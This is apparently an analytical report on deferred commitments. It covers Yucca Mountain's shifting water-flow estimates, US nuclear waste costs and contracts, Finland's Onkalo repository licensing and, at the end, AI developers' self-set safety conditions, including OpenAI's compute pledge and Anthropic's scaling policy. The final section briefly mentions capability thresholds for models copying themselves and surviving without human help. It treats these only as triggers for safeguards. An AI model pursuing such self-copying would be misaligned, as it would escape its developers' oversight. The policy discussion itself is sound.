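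The agency cannot decide whether to grant a licence until it resolves about 300 contentions, which are formal objections from Nevada and others affected by the project. The Department has done nothing to resume the process, and Congress has not funded it.

### How the estimates of water flow changed

The scientific case for Yucca Mountain changed considerably while the legal commitment to it remained in force. Much of the change concerned water, which can corrode waste containers and carry radioactive material out of the rock.

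Researchers first drilled at Yucca Mountain in 1978 to investigate the rock below the water table. They found that the groundwater was warm and moved easily through cracks, which made that rock a poor choice for a repository. In 1982, the year of the Act, scientists at the US Geological Survey suggested using the drier rock above the water table instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft rules covered only repositories below the water table, so the agency had to rewrite them, which took until 1985.

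The new plan put the waste about 300 metres below the surface and about 200 metres above the water table. The site gets only about 170 mm of rain a year, and most of it never enters the rock. The question was how much does, and by what route.

In 1983 a team from the Geological Survey assumed that about 6 mm of water a year, or 3% of the 200 mm of rain, entered the mountain and ran down through cracks in the harder layers. The following year, two other scientists proposed that at most 4.5 mm a year entered, and that porous layers above the repository sent much of it sideways towards faults. On this view, hardly any water would reach the waste. Hydrologists also believed that cracks carried water only when the surrounding rock was nearly saturated, and the rock at Yucca Mountain was not.

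The Department's early safety calculations relied on the second account. Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2013), in *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, trace how the figures changed:

| Estimate | Water flow, in mm a year | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geological Survey model, 1983 | 6 | Water runs down through cracks |
| First safety assessment, 1984 | 0.1 and 0.5 in today's climate | Layers above the repository divert most of the water |
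| Safety assessment, 1991 | 1 on average | The same diversion |
| Later estimate, 2003 | About 5 on average | Water runs down through a small share of the cracks |

The low figures mattered because the first assessment assumed 33,000 thin-walled stainless steel containers that would fail after 300 to 1,000 years. For most of the 10,000 years the assessment covered, the rock would have to hold back the waste, and the rock's dryness was a large part of the case for the site.

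Evidence against the diversion theory accumulated through the 1990s. *Evolution of the conceptual model of unsaturated zone hydrology at Yucca Mountain* (Flint, Flint and colleagues, 2001) lists measurements of moisture in boreholes, pockets of trapped water, and rock temperatures that suggested more water was getting in than earlier estimates had allowed for. At the higher rates, the layers above could not divert the water sideways and the solid rock around the repository could not carry all of it, so the rest had to be moving through cracks.

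The best-known evidence came from a tunnel, 8 km long and 7.6 metres wide, that the Department dug into the mountain. Scientists found chlorine-36 there, a radioactive form of chlorine that nuclear weapons tests had spread through the atmosphere from the 1950s, so any water that carried it into the mountain must have entered since then. According to the Reynolds School of Journalism at the University of Nevada, Reno, the water had passed through more than 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) of rock in less than 50 years. Earlier estimates had predicted thousands of years.

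Only some of the water moved this fast, and most samples from the tunnel contained much older water. *Use of chlorine-36 and other geochemical data* concludes that a fast route appears to need a fault or similar structure cutting through the porous layer above the repository. Two teams later retested the rock; one found high levels of chlorine-36 again, and the other could not confirm them. Tritium, another trace of the weapons tests, also indicated young water near known faults.

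The 1991 assessment underestimated the flow of water in today's climate by a factor of at least ten. The repository it assessed covered about 5.6 square kilometres. At 0.5 mm of water a year, about 2.8 million litres would pass through that area annually, and at 5 mm, about 28 million. Only a small part would drip onto the waste, because rock tends to draw water around an open tunnel.

This does not show that the site is unsafe. One geologist argued in 1983 that fast drainage would be an advantage, because water that runs quickly through cracks spends less time in contact with the containers. The first assessment also tried flows of 5 and 20 mm, but attributed them to a much wetter future climate. The regulator's favourable findings came long after the revision and covered a million years instead of 10,000.

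The history is more worrying as an example of how experts assess safety. Flint and colleagues think the simple model of 1983 was perhaps closer to the view of 2000 than any model in between. The assessments of 1984 and 1991 both gave low figures, but the second only weakly confirmed the first because both relied on the same theory of diversion. The ten favourable papers have the same problem on a larger scale. The 1991 team reduced their reliance on the theory by also running a model in which water flowed down cracks. Measurements inside the mountain later exposed the error, before anyone buried waste there.

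### Politics or geology

People who followed the project disagree about why it failed, but many blame politics. Jay Silberg, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle* (2026), attributes the failure to Harry Reid, the Nevada senator who used his position as Senate majority leader to stop the project. Sam Thernstrom, who runs an energy policy group, concludes that "ignoring the politics of the host community is not a viable strategy". The congressional memo likewise describes the 2010 withdrawal as a policy decision rather than a technical one.

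Others doubt that the mountain is a suitable site. Tyler, a geologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, points out that water seeps through it much faster than the repository's designers expected. Nevada and other opponents have also set out their objections in the 300 contentions, but the agency has never finished hearing them, so nobody knows how many would hold up under its review.

Political opposition explains the end of the project well, but it explains the missed deadline much less convincingly. The administration abandoned the project while the technical review was still under way, and the completed review was favourable. But in 1998, twelve years before the withdrawal, the Department was still assessing whether a repository at Yucca Mountain was viable. Fieldwork had stopped for more than five years, and scientists were revising their account of how water moved through the rock.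 Even with Nevada's full support, the Department would have been very unlikely to open a repository on time.

The 1987 decision to study only Yucca Mountain made both problems worse. Studying one site was cheaper than studying several, but it left the government without an alternative if the geology proved unsuitable or the state refused. Trouble at Yucca Mountain could now stop the whole programme, whereas trouble at one site under the original plan would have delayed only part of it. The decision also gave Nevada good reason to feel that Congress had singled it out.

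### What the delay has cost

The country's commercial spent fuel, more than 99,000 tons, is now spread over 75 sites in 33 states. About a quarter of these sites no longer have a working reactor. The government had $51 billion in the Nuclear Waste Fund at the end of September 2025, but no disposal site to spend it on.

In November 2013 a court ruled that the Department could not keep charging for disposal without a disposal plan, and the Department suspended the fee in May 2014. Customers had been paying about $750 million a year into the fund, so by September 2026 it had missed roughly $9 billion in fees. Reactors produced about 25,000 tons of spent fuel in that time, about a quarter of the present total, and customers paid no fee on the electricity generated from it.

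Utilities sued the government for the cost of storing fuel it should have collected. They have received $12.2 billion so far, including $500 million in fiscal year 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025. The Department of Energy estimates that it may owe up to $44 billion more. The total could reach about $56 billion, more than the government has saved for disposal.

Taxpayers pay the damages through a permanent account for claims against the government. Congress does not have to approve these payments, but it must approve any money to license or build a repository. In its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $12.04 million, the same amount as in the two previous years, to manage the fund, administer the contracts and keep Yucca Mountain secure, among other tasks. In 2025 the government spent about 90 times as much on damages as Congress provided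 for the waste programme.

People who favour waiting can point out that none of this has led to a disaster. The congressional memo describes the fuel as "currently stored safely", and utilities have kept it that way for decades longer than they planned. If the Department had opened Yucca Mountain in 1998, relying on its early assessments, it would have started burying fuel just as scientists were learning that the water flow was much higher than they had assumed. Because of the delay, the fuel was still within reach in casks and engineers could change the design.

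Storage has remained safe because someone has kept paying for it, and a record of several decades is weak evidence of whether people will still do so in several centuries. The amount of stored waste also grows each year. Bowen and Ponangi expect existing reactors to produce another 40,000 tons before their current licences end, and the Department of Energy estimates that 83,000 tons could be added by 2070.

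Central storage could at least remove spent fuel from the closed sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed private companies to store spent fuel in Texas and New Mexico, and the licences survived court challenges. But the courts ruled on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the Nuclear Waste Policy Act allows private companies to store government-owned fuel.

### Easier terms for new reactors

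The government responded to its losses by changing the terms for new reactors, not by working faster on a repository. About 17 years ago, when utilities were planning new plants, the Department began to use an amended version of the standard contract. Bowen and Ponangi single out two changes: a much later date for taking the fuel and new limits on what the government owes if it fails to do so.

Under the amended contract, the Department must take all of a reactor's fuel within ten years after the reactor's licence, including any extension, expires. If a reactor starts in 2030 and runs for 60 years, its licence ends in 2090 and the government has until 2100 to remove the last of the fuel. An engineer who is 30 when the reactor starts would be 100 by then. The Department testified to Congress in 2010 that any liability for a reactor opening in 2020 would probably not arise until the end of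 the century.

If the government misses even this deadline, the contract limits damages to $5 million a year, in 2008 dollars adjusted for inflation. This gives people making decisions today little incentive to meet it. At a discount rate of 3% a year above inflation, paying $5 million every year from 2100, forever, has a present value of about $19 million in 2008 dollars, or roughly $30 million at today's prices. Even if the government never collected this reactor's fuel, the present value of the maximum penalty would be less than three years of the waste programme's current budget.

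The Department may not have to pay even that, because the contract excuses delays beyond the Department's control and lists "acts or inaction of Congress" among the possible causes. Congress has to authorise and fund any repository. If it does neither, the Department can argue that the delay was not its fault, although Congress and the Department are both part of the government that made the promise.

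Bowen and Ponangi find the changes understandable as a way to limit taxpayers' losses, but they object that the Department now has almost no reason to act, and that utilities, states and towns have little assurance that anyone will ever take the fuel. The Department let the public comment on the original contract but not on the amended one, and it seems never to have explained why it changed the terms. Bowen and Ponangi would like Congress to hold a hearing or press the Department for an earlier date.

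A few states have set stricter terms. In Maine, regulators can approve a nuclear plant only if there is a permanent place for its used fuel. Oregon requires a state council to find a place for the fuel before a new plant can get its site certificate, and Connecticut and California have similar policies. These laws resemble Sweden's 1977 condition, but if a law demands an actual site, a plant's owner cannot satisfy it with only a design.

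### The plan of 2026

The Trump administration wants to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050, which has made the waste problem more urgent. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", where companies would make fuel, enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel and dispose of waste. In exchange for taking the waste, a state would get jobs and investment. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) puts the possible investment at up to $50 billion and the jobs at nearly 25,000.

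This approach addresses the political explanation for Yucca Mountain's failure by starting with states that want to take part. The Department received 28 applications from 26 states. In July, it reached preliminary agreements with five of them (Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah). West Virginia became the sixth in September, according to the memo reproduced by Hill Heat.

The six states' commitments are less clear. KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the first five agreed to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help. According to the congressional memo, the memoranda state only a shared intention to keep exploring the idea. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said he needed to know much more before he could support "the rest of the country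 dumping its nuclear waste on Louisiana".

On 1 December the Department chose three of the states to begin drafting host agreements, Patel (2026) reports in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*. KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus* notes that the announcement left out Louisiana and Idaho. The announcement also gave no timetable, although the Department had said in January that it expected the first facilities to open around 2027.

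Local consent may also be fragile. An environmental group in Utah told KSL that it did not want the state to become "the nation's dumping ground", and the state's legislators have not yet passed the law that would permit a campus. The Department has not yet shown that any proposed site has suitable rock for a repository. A willing host solves the problem that stopped Yucca Mountain in 2010, but the new sites still need the kind of geological research that made the original deadline unrealistic.

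Congress would also have to change the law, which still names Yucca Mountain as the only candidate. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) describes "legislative principles" that the White House circulated in July, which would let the Department work with willing states instead. The White House also wants Congress to bring back the fee. *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026) reports that members of both parties approved of the plan but were in no hurry to act.

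Mike Levin, a Democratic congressman from California, has suggested that the government should first spend the money it already has, and that any new fee could depend on milestones. Customers would then pay as the work progressed, whereas under the original Act they paid for three decades without getting a repository.

Nevada's politicians want to be certain that the old plan is over. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the state's two senators planned a bill in August to rule out the site permanently. *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* (Boger, 2026) describes a similar effort in October by Nevada Democrats, including Congresswoman Dina Titus. The administration and its Nevada opponents now want much the same thing, but repeal would also remove the only site the law allows before another is ready.

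### Reprocessing again

The campuses revive the hope of reprocessing spent fuel, which American planners shared when they built the existing reactors. Cost helped to defeat the idea then, and energy analysts told Bloomberg Government that it is still an obstacle. Supporters of reprocessing promise almost the same benefits as they did before that disappointment, a pattern that sociologists of expectations have observed in other technologies.

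Reprocessing could change the kind of waste that needs burying, but it would not remove the need for a repository. Sweden's first design relied on reprocessing and still needed a repository for the waste that came back solidified in glass. The Department of Energy also lists final disposal as a separate function of its proposed campuses, alongside reprocessing. If officials treated reprocessing as a reason to put off the search for a site, they would be promising reprocessing on top of a repository, and the country would still have to deliver both.

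Reactor owners have so far recovered much of the cost of the repository's delay by suing, because their contract set a date. Electricity customers paid for a service they did not receive, and taxpayers, including many who never used nuclear electricity, are now paying the damages. Towns near closed reactors still have fuel they expected the government to remove. For new reactors, the amended contract shifts more of the risk to the owners and to people who will live near the plants around 2100, most of whom are now too young to object to the terms or not yet born.

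## Onkalo: how a repository reached an operating licence

Finland also hoped at first to send its spent fuel abroad. The Soviet Union had agreed to take back the fuel from the two reactors it supplied at Loviisa, on the south coast, and Finland shipped fuel to the Soviet Union, and later to Russia, from 1981 to 1996. Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), which owned two Swedish-built reactors at Olkiluoto on the west coast, had no such agreement. In 1979 its board decided against reprocessing abroad because of the cost.

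In 1983 the government set out a national programme for the waste. According to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*, it still preferred to dispose of the fuel abroad, but it told the industry to prepare for disposal in Finland as well. The industry had to choose a site by the end of 2000. Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* and the American research laboratory PNNL report that construction was to start around 2010 and disposal in 2020, although Posiva's page says disposal was to start in 2022.

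### From timetable to licence

In 1994 Finland's parliament banned the export and import of nuclear waste, which left disposal in Finland as the only plan. The following year TVO and Fortum, the owner of the Loviisa reactors, founded Posiva to bury the spent fuel from both plants.

By then TVO had screened the whole country, cut the list to 85 areas, and, in 1987, picked five for preliminary study. That year's Nuclear Energy Act gave the host municipality a veto. By 1999 four candidates remained. *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (Palonen, 2016), a paper from Posiva, reports that all four met the safety requirements with considerable margins and that the calculations gave no objective way to rank them. Nothing required Posiva to find the best site in Finland, so it gave most weight to local acceptance, which was highest where people already lived near reactors. Choosing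 Olkiluoto also meant moving less fuel.

Olkiluoto is in Eurajoki, a municipality of about 6,000 people. Posiva agreed to lease a manor house from Eurajoki and to pay for a new centre for the elderly, and in January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository. Opponents appealed to the courts, which delayed the government's decision until 21 December 2000, ten days before the deadline set in 1983. Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Palonen writes that an overwhelming majority of those in favour were on record as opposing nuclear power, mainly new reactors. That is hard to reconcile with the same parliament's decision a year later to approve a fifth reactor, Olkiluoto 3, and repository space for its fuel. Finland, too, was adding reactors while relying on a repository that did not exist yet, although it at least had a site and a municipality willing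 to host it.

The decision of 2000 committed the government to very little. According to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001), it let Posiva dig an underground research facility, later named Onkalo, and study the rock in detail. The decision would lapse if Posiva did not apply for a construction licence within 15 years. Posiva would also need an operating licence after that, and the government would reconsider the whole project at each stage. The government would owe Posiva no compensation if it refused a construction licence.

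Posiva started digging in 2004. It arranged to submit a draft construction application in 2009 so that the regulator could point out gaps, and it submitted the final application in December 2012. The government granted the construction licence in November 2015. Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021 and received it on 22 October 2026.

| Step | Plan of 1983 | What happened | Delay |
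| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of site | End of 2000 | Government decision in December 2000, ratified in May 2001 | At most five months |
| Start of construction | About 2010 | December 2016 | About six years |
| Start of disposal | 2020 | Licence in October 2026, no start date | About six years so far |

The plan allowed 37 years from the government's decision to the first disposal. Finland has now taken 43, about 16% longer, and the overrun is still growing. The American government gave itself about 15 years and is almost 29 years late. Nearly all of Finland's delay arose before construction began. The plan allowed ten years from the start of construction to the first disposal, and Posiva got its licence a little less than ten years after it began building.

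### Canister, clay, backfill and rock

The Finnish government's safety rules require several barriers, so that neither a fault in any one of them nor a foreseeable change in the geology endangers long-term safety. Posiva meets this rule with KBS-3, the Swedish design that grew out of the 1977 law on fuelling new reactors.

The fuel first spends at least 20 years in interim storage. Posiva then seals it, at a plant above ground, in a canister with an iron interior for strength and a copper shell to resist corrosion. According to Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023), the plant closes the lid by friction stir welding, in which a rotating tool softens and mixes the metal without melting it, and checks the seam with ultrasound. The canister goes into a vertical hole in the floor of a tunnel about 430 metres underground. Blocks of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, fill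 the space around it. Once a tunnel has all its canisters, about 30, Posiva fills the tunnel with more swelling clay and plugs it with reinforced concrete.

| Barrier | Its ordinary job | What it does if another barrier fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron and copper canister | Keeps groundwater away from the fuel | If the clay or rock lets in more water than expected, the water still has to get through the copper |
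| Bentonite around the canister | Stops water from flowing past the copper and cushions it against small movements of the rock | If a canister leaks, radioactive material can only seep slowly through the clay |
| Tunnel backfill and plug | Hold the bentonite in place and keep the tunnel from becoming a channel for water | If material gets past the bentonite, they slow its movement along the tunnel |
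| Bedrock | Keeps the waste away from people and gives the canister and clay stable conditions | If the canister and clay both fail, it delays the material on its way to the surface |

The barriers are good protection against isolated faults. If one canister in a thousand had a bad weld, roughly three of the 3,300 or so that Posiva expects to bury would leak early, and the clay and rock would have to contain those leaks. But a mistake about how fast copper corrodes would apply to every canister. The barriers also depend on one another, since the copper lasts longer if the clay stays in place, and the clay stays in place only if the rock and backfill confine it.

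### Calculating safety for 100,000 years

Nobody can test a repository for as long as it has to work, so Posiva had to argue from experiments and models. Its safety case describes how the repository and its surroundings will probably develop, then adds variations and possible disturbances. From these, Posiva picked the most important ways radioactive material could escape, calculated the doses to people and wildlife, and compared them with the legal limits. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK (2015), concluded before construction that doses would stay below the limits "with high probability".

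The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent two years among the experts who assembled the safety case. According to the Long Now Foundation, they had to ask how fast the Finnish coast will keep rising out of the Baltic, where lakes and rivers will form, and how people and animals will live there. The answers affect the calculated doses, because a leak that reaches the seabed will probably harm fewer people than one that reaches a farm's well.

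Ialenti could describe how the experts reasoned about the distant future, but he could not establish through fieldwork whether they were right. Ice ages make that especially hard to judge. Posiva calculated that 10,000 years of dry cold would freeze the ground to a depth of 60 to 240 metres, and that permafrost would need about 100,000 such years to reach 400 metres, which it considered unlikely. The geologist Matti Saarnisto objected in 2008 that any forecast of the site's safety beyond the next glaciation was speculation. The earthquake record in Posiva's construction application ran from 1965 to 2012, less than 0.05% of 100,000 years, and STUK told the company to keep collecting data.

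STUK also made Posiva demonstrate the testable parts of its plan. Before digging the tunnels for the waste, Posiva had to show that it could install the canisters, clay and backfill accurately enough. While building the first of those tunnels, it had to prove that its method for identifying suitable rock was reliable. STUK considered the safety case good enough for construction but wanted it clearer, easier to trace and more reliable before Posiva applied for an operating licence.

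### The regulator's review

STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000, according to Xinhua. That equals nine or ten people working on it full time for 26 years.

The last part of the review fell far behind schedule. STUK began to examine the operating application in May 2022, and the ministry in charge wanted its opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry then moved the deadline to the end of 2024, then to the end of 2025 and finally to June 2026. STUK missed that deadline too and published its assessment on 4 August 2026, 31 months after the original date. Posiva had hoped to start operating in March 2024.

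STUK attributed much of the delay to Posiva. In early 2025 it complained of "deficiencies and inconsistencies" in the company's material, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review*. Posiva also kept changing the plant, and STUK had to check new documents for each change against the long-term safety case. Later that year STUK was still waiting for most of the test-run reports on systems important to safety. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reports that STUK had placed Posiva's organisation under enhanced supervision in autumn 2024 to see whether it was ready to run the facility.

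One of the changes was to a main barrier, for which Posiva had chosen a different clay from the one in its original plans. When the ministry granted the third extension, the company was still trying to demonstrate how the new clay would perform. STUK said at the time that it had found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects still needed analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. In its annual report for 2025, Posiva wrote that the review had "progressed fairly well" apart from "small delays".

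STUK's August assessment found that the facility met the safety requirements. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK also proposed conditions, including an early reassessment of safety, an updated long-term safety case and additions to some of Posiva's plans. Some work on long-term safety will therefore continue after the licence is granted.

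STUK could hold out more easily than the Swedish inspectorate could in 1979, when two finished reactors had yet to be loaded with fuel. Finland's reactors kept running during the review and their spent fuel stayed in interim storage, so a delay cost the owners money but did not stop them from selling electricity. Still, STUK was under pressure to approve the project, because refusing it after the country had worked on it for four decades would have been awkward. The repeated extensions suggest that STUK did not simply give way, but they don't show how close it came to refusing.

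### The dispute over copper

The strongest scientific challenge to the design came from Sweden. The safety case assumes that copper hardly corrodes in deep groundwater, which contains no dissolved oxygen. In 1986, Gunnar Hultquist of Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology reported experiments that suggested otherwise. He, Peter Szakálos and other colleagues published further results between 2007 and 2018. They concluded that copper can take oxygen from water molecules, so canisters in contact with groundwater might corrode faster than is safe.

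Posiva and SKB, its Swedish counterpart, rejected this. They said that a repeat of the experiment had detected no corrosion, and cited their own continuing research and modelling. Each side has questioned whether the other's test conditions were suitable for such sensitive measurements.

A 5-centimetre layer of copper can lose no more than half a micrometre a year on average if it has to last 100,000 years, or a twentieth of a micrometre if it has to last a million. Researchers have to measure these very small effects over a few years, then assume that the rate stays the same or slows for thousands of times as long. A failure to reproduce the corrosion is good evidence against the Stockholm group's claim, but a small difference in the purity of the water or the seal on a vessel could affect either result.

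In Sweden, the environmental court's demand for more evidence on the copper canisters threatened to stop the repository, but the government eventually approved it. In Finland, the same canister drew little public argument, and STUK found in 2026 that the facility as a whole met the requirements. Both governments have therefore accepted the canister, but the experimental disagreement continues.

### What the licence leaves open

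Posiva had not yet buried any spent fuel when the government granted the licence. World Nuclear News' *Trial run at Finnish repository starts* describes the company's rehearsals, which used no spent fuel. Posiva drilled the first hole meant for a real canister only in late August 2026. The hole is 8.4 metres deep and took about ten hours to drill, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). Posiva needs about 3,300 such holes, and the centre of each may stray no more than 25 millimetres from the vertical. It plans to dig about 100 tunnels over the next century, so most of the rock that will hold the waste is still untouched, and Posiva will have to judge its quality as it digs.

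STUK must also complete a final inspection before Posiva can begin. Posiva had aimed to be ready by the end of 2026, but its statement on the licence, quoted in eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), gave no detailed schedule for starting.

Posiva has to give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years of the licence, by October 2036. At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, it could have buried nearly 600 by then, close to a fifth of the total. If the update showed a serious problem, Posiva would have to change the design for the rest and decide whether to dig up those already buried. Posiva told the government in 1999 that retrieving the fuel would be possible.

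The licence runs to the end of 2070. Even at 60 canisters a year from the start, Posiva could bury only about 2,600 by then, so it will need another licence to finish. According to World Nuclear News, disposal should continue into the 2120s, after which Posiva will close the repository and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel. The design does not rely on anyone monitoring the site after that, which spares later generations the work but makes people less likely to notice a leak early.

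### Explanations for Finland's progress

Finnish law requires the companies that produce the waste to dispose of it and pay for the disposal. They pay into a state fund, which held €2.6 billion at the end of 2019, against an estimated total cost of €3.3 billion for disposal and for dismantling the reactors. The fund also serves as a guarantee if an owner fails to do its part. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) notes that TVO and Fortum remain responsible for ensuring Posiva has enough money to operate. In the United States, customers paid the government to take the fuel, and the utilities had no power to build a repository themselves when the government failed to.

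Making reactor owners responsible probably explains much of the difference between Finland and the United States, but it cannot explain why Finland overtook Sweden. Swedish reactor owners also have to pay for and build their repository, and they invented the design and plan to use similar rock. SKB applied to build its repository in 2011, a year before Posiva. Posiva had its construction licence within three years, but SKB was still dealing with the court's questions about copper in 2018.

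Social scientists who study Finnish nuclear policy point to a high level of trust in the state, in experts and in technology. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named "the stability of the society" as a condition for the licence. TVO, Fortum, the ministry and STUK dominated the discussion, and newspapers relied heavily on them for information. Markku Lehtonen, one of the social scientists, describes a certain civic passivity in Finnish political culture.

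Trust of this kind speeds up unsound projects as much as sound ones. Finland had few independent experts and little press interest, so a flaw in the copper canister would have been less likely to come to light there. Fortunately, Swedish researchers were testing the same design in public, and Posiva and STUK could draw on a debate that was almost absent in Finland.

The municipal veto mattered because Posiva could not proceed without Eurajoki's consent. When Nevada, which has no nuclear power plants, refused a repository, Congress overrode it. But Eurajoki was an unusually easy place to seek consent. It had hosted reactors since the 1970s and already stored spent fuel, so refusing the repository would not have left it free of nuclear waste. Even so, residents were divided in a later survey, with 42% in favour of disposal there and 36% opposed.

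Geology made consent easier to obtain. Finland has old, stable bedrock in many places, and since all four candidate sites passed the safety assessment, Posiva could choose the one whose council was willing. If only one site in the country had been suitable, a veto there might have ended the programme. The small quantity of waste also helps. Onkalo's limit is 6,500 tons, about a fifteenth of what American reactors have already produced. But suitable rock cannot be the whole explanation, because the geologists who advised the American government in 1957 thought the United States also had many usable sites.

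Taking decisions in stages probably also helped. Parliament could approve Olkiluoto in 2001 without claiming to know that a repository there would be safe, because Posiva still had to study the rock and apply for two more licences. The draft application of 2009 gave STUK a chance to find gaps while they were still fairly easy to fix. The American programme had stages too, but after 1987 it had only one site to take through them. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because there are only three countries to compare and they differ in so many ways. The owners' duty to build seems to have been important in both Finland and Sweden, and Finland's lead over Sweden probably owes more to its politics than to its engineering.

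The basic design is much older than the licence. Swedish engineers published KBS-3 in 1983, the year Finland set its timetable. According to Finnish Energy, TVO's early plan was already based on the Swedish idea of placing copper and cast-iron canisters deep in the bedrock. Finland needed 43 years to find a willing municipality, study the rock, learn to make and install the parts, and satisfy a regulator that they would work together. Bentonite clay had been in the Swedish plans since 1977, but at the end of 2025 STUK was still waiting for Posiva to show how its chosen clay would perform.

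## Conditions AI developers set themselves, and how they were kept

Posiva had to satisfy an outside regulator before it could bury any fuel. AI developers have mostly written their own conditions for continuing, and they also judge whether they have met them. The usual form is a conditional commitment, which has four parts:

- a capability threshold, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon;
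- a test that shows when a model is close to the threshold;
- a safeguard that the company must have in place by then;
- a consequence if the safeguard is missing, such as a pause in training.

A company that postpones a safeguard in this way doesn't have to build it until a model is about to need it. The most important part of the commitment is what the company must do if the safeguard isn't ready, because a company that can carry on without it has promised very little.

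### OpenAI's pledge and its research intern

OpenAI set no consequence for breaking its Superalignment pledge of July 2023. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, "over the next four years", without explaining how to count it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the Superalignment team never learned whether this meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing until mid-2026 and still kept its word. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the alignment problem, not to one team, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted.

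Instead of the promised share, the team got an allocation from the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews, according to Kahn's sources. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. One source told Kahn that the team had been short of computing from the start. Five others said the shortage got worse after Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost influence when Altman returned. The pledge seems to have depended on having someone senior enough to argue for it.

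OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work on how to make later models safe.

OpenAI did meet a later target for capability. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces it to October 2025, when Altman set a date of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research and March 2028 for a more capable researcher. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had such an assistant, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every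 day worked by the research staff. They still needed supervision, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI delivered its automated research intern on time, more than two years after the safety pledge collapsed. The company had a commercial reason to fund the intern whether or not it announced a date. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself.

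### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had all four parts of a conditional commitment. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried to get catastrophic help from it and failed.

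The company was to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give an early warning, with a sixfold buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning would start at 100. A model that narrowly avoided it at 99 would be tested again at 396, still below the dangerous level. With a threefold buffer, the warning would start at 200, and a model that avoided it at 199 would not be tested again until 796, past the dangerous level.

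If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too conservative. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

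Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined, and compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its announcement of the policy said that the ASL-4 safeguards might require solving open research problems, such as how to show from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. The policy was therefore, among other things, a plan to defer alignment problems, and an unusually strict one, because Anthropic would have to stop if the research was not ready.

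### Promises kept, changed and dropped

| Promise of 2023 | What happened | Anthropic's reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put ASL-3 safeguards in place when models need them | Kept in May 2025, after changes to the standard | Some of the excluded threats did not match the risks in question |
| Test every three months | Changed to six months in October 2024 | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
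| Keep a sixfold buffer | Dropped in October 2024 | Nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence |
| Require ASL-3 safeguards for early signs of self-copying | Changed in October 2024 to a trigger for more testing | The ability did not call for those safeguards at that level |
| Define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Dropped in March 2025 | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
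| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026, except in certain circumstances | A company that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful ones |

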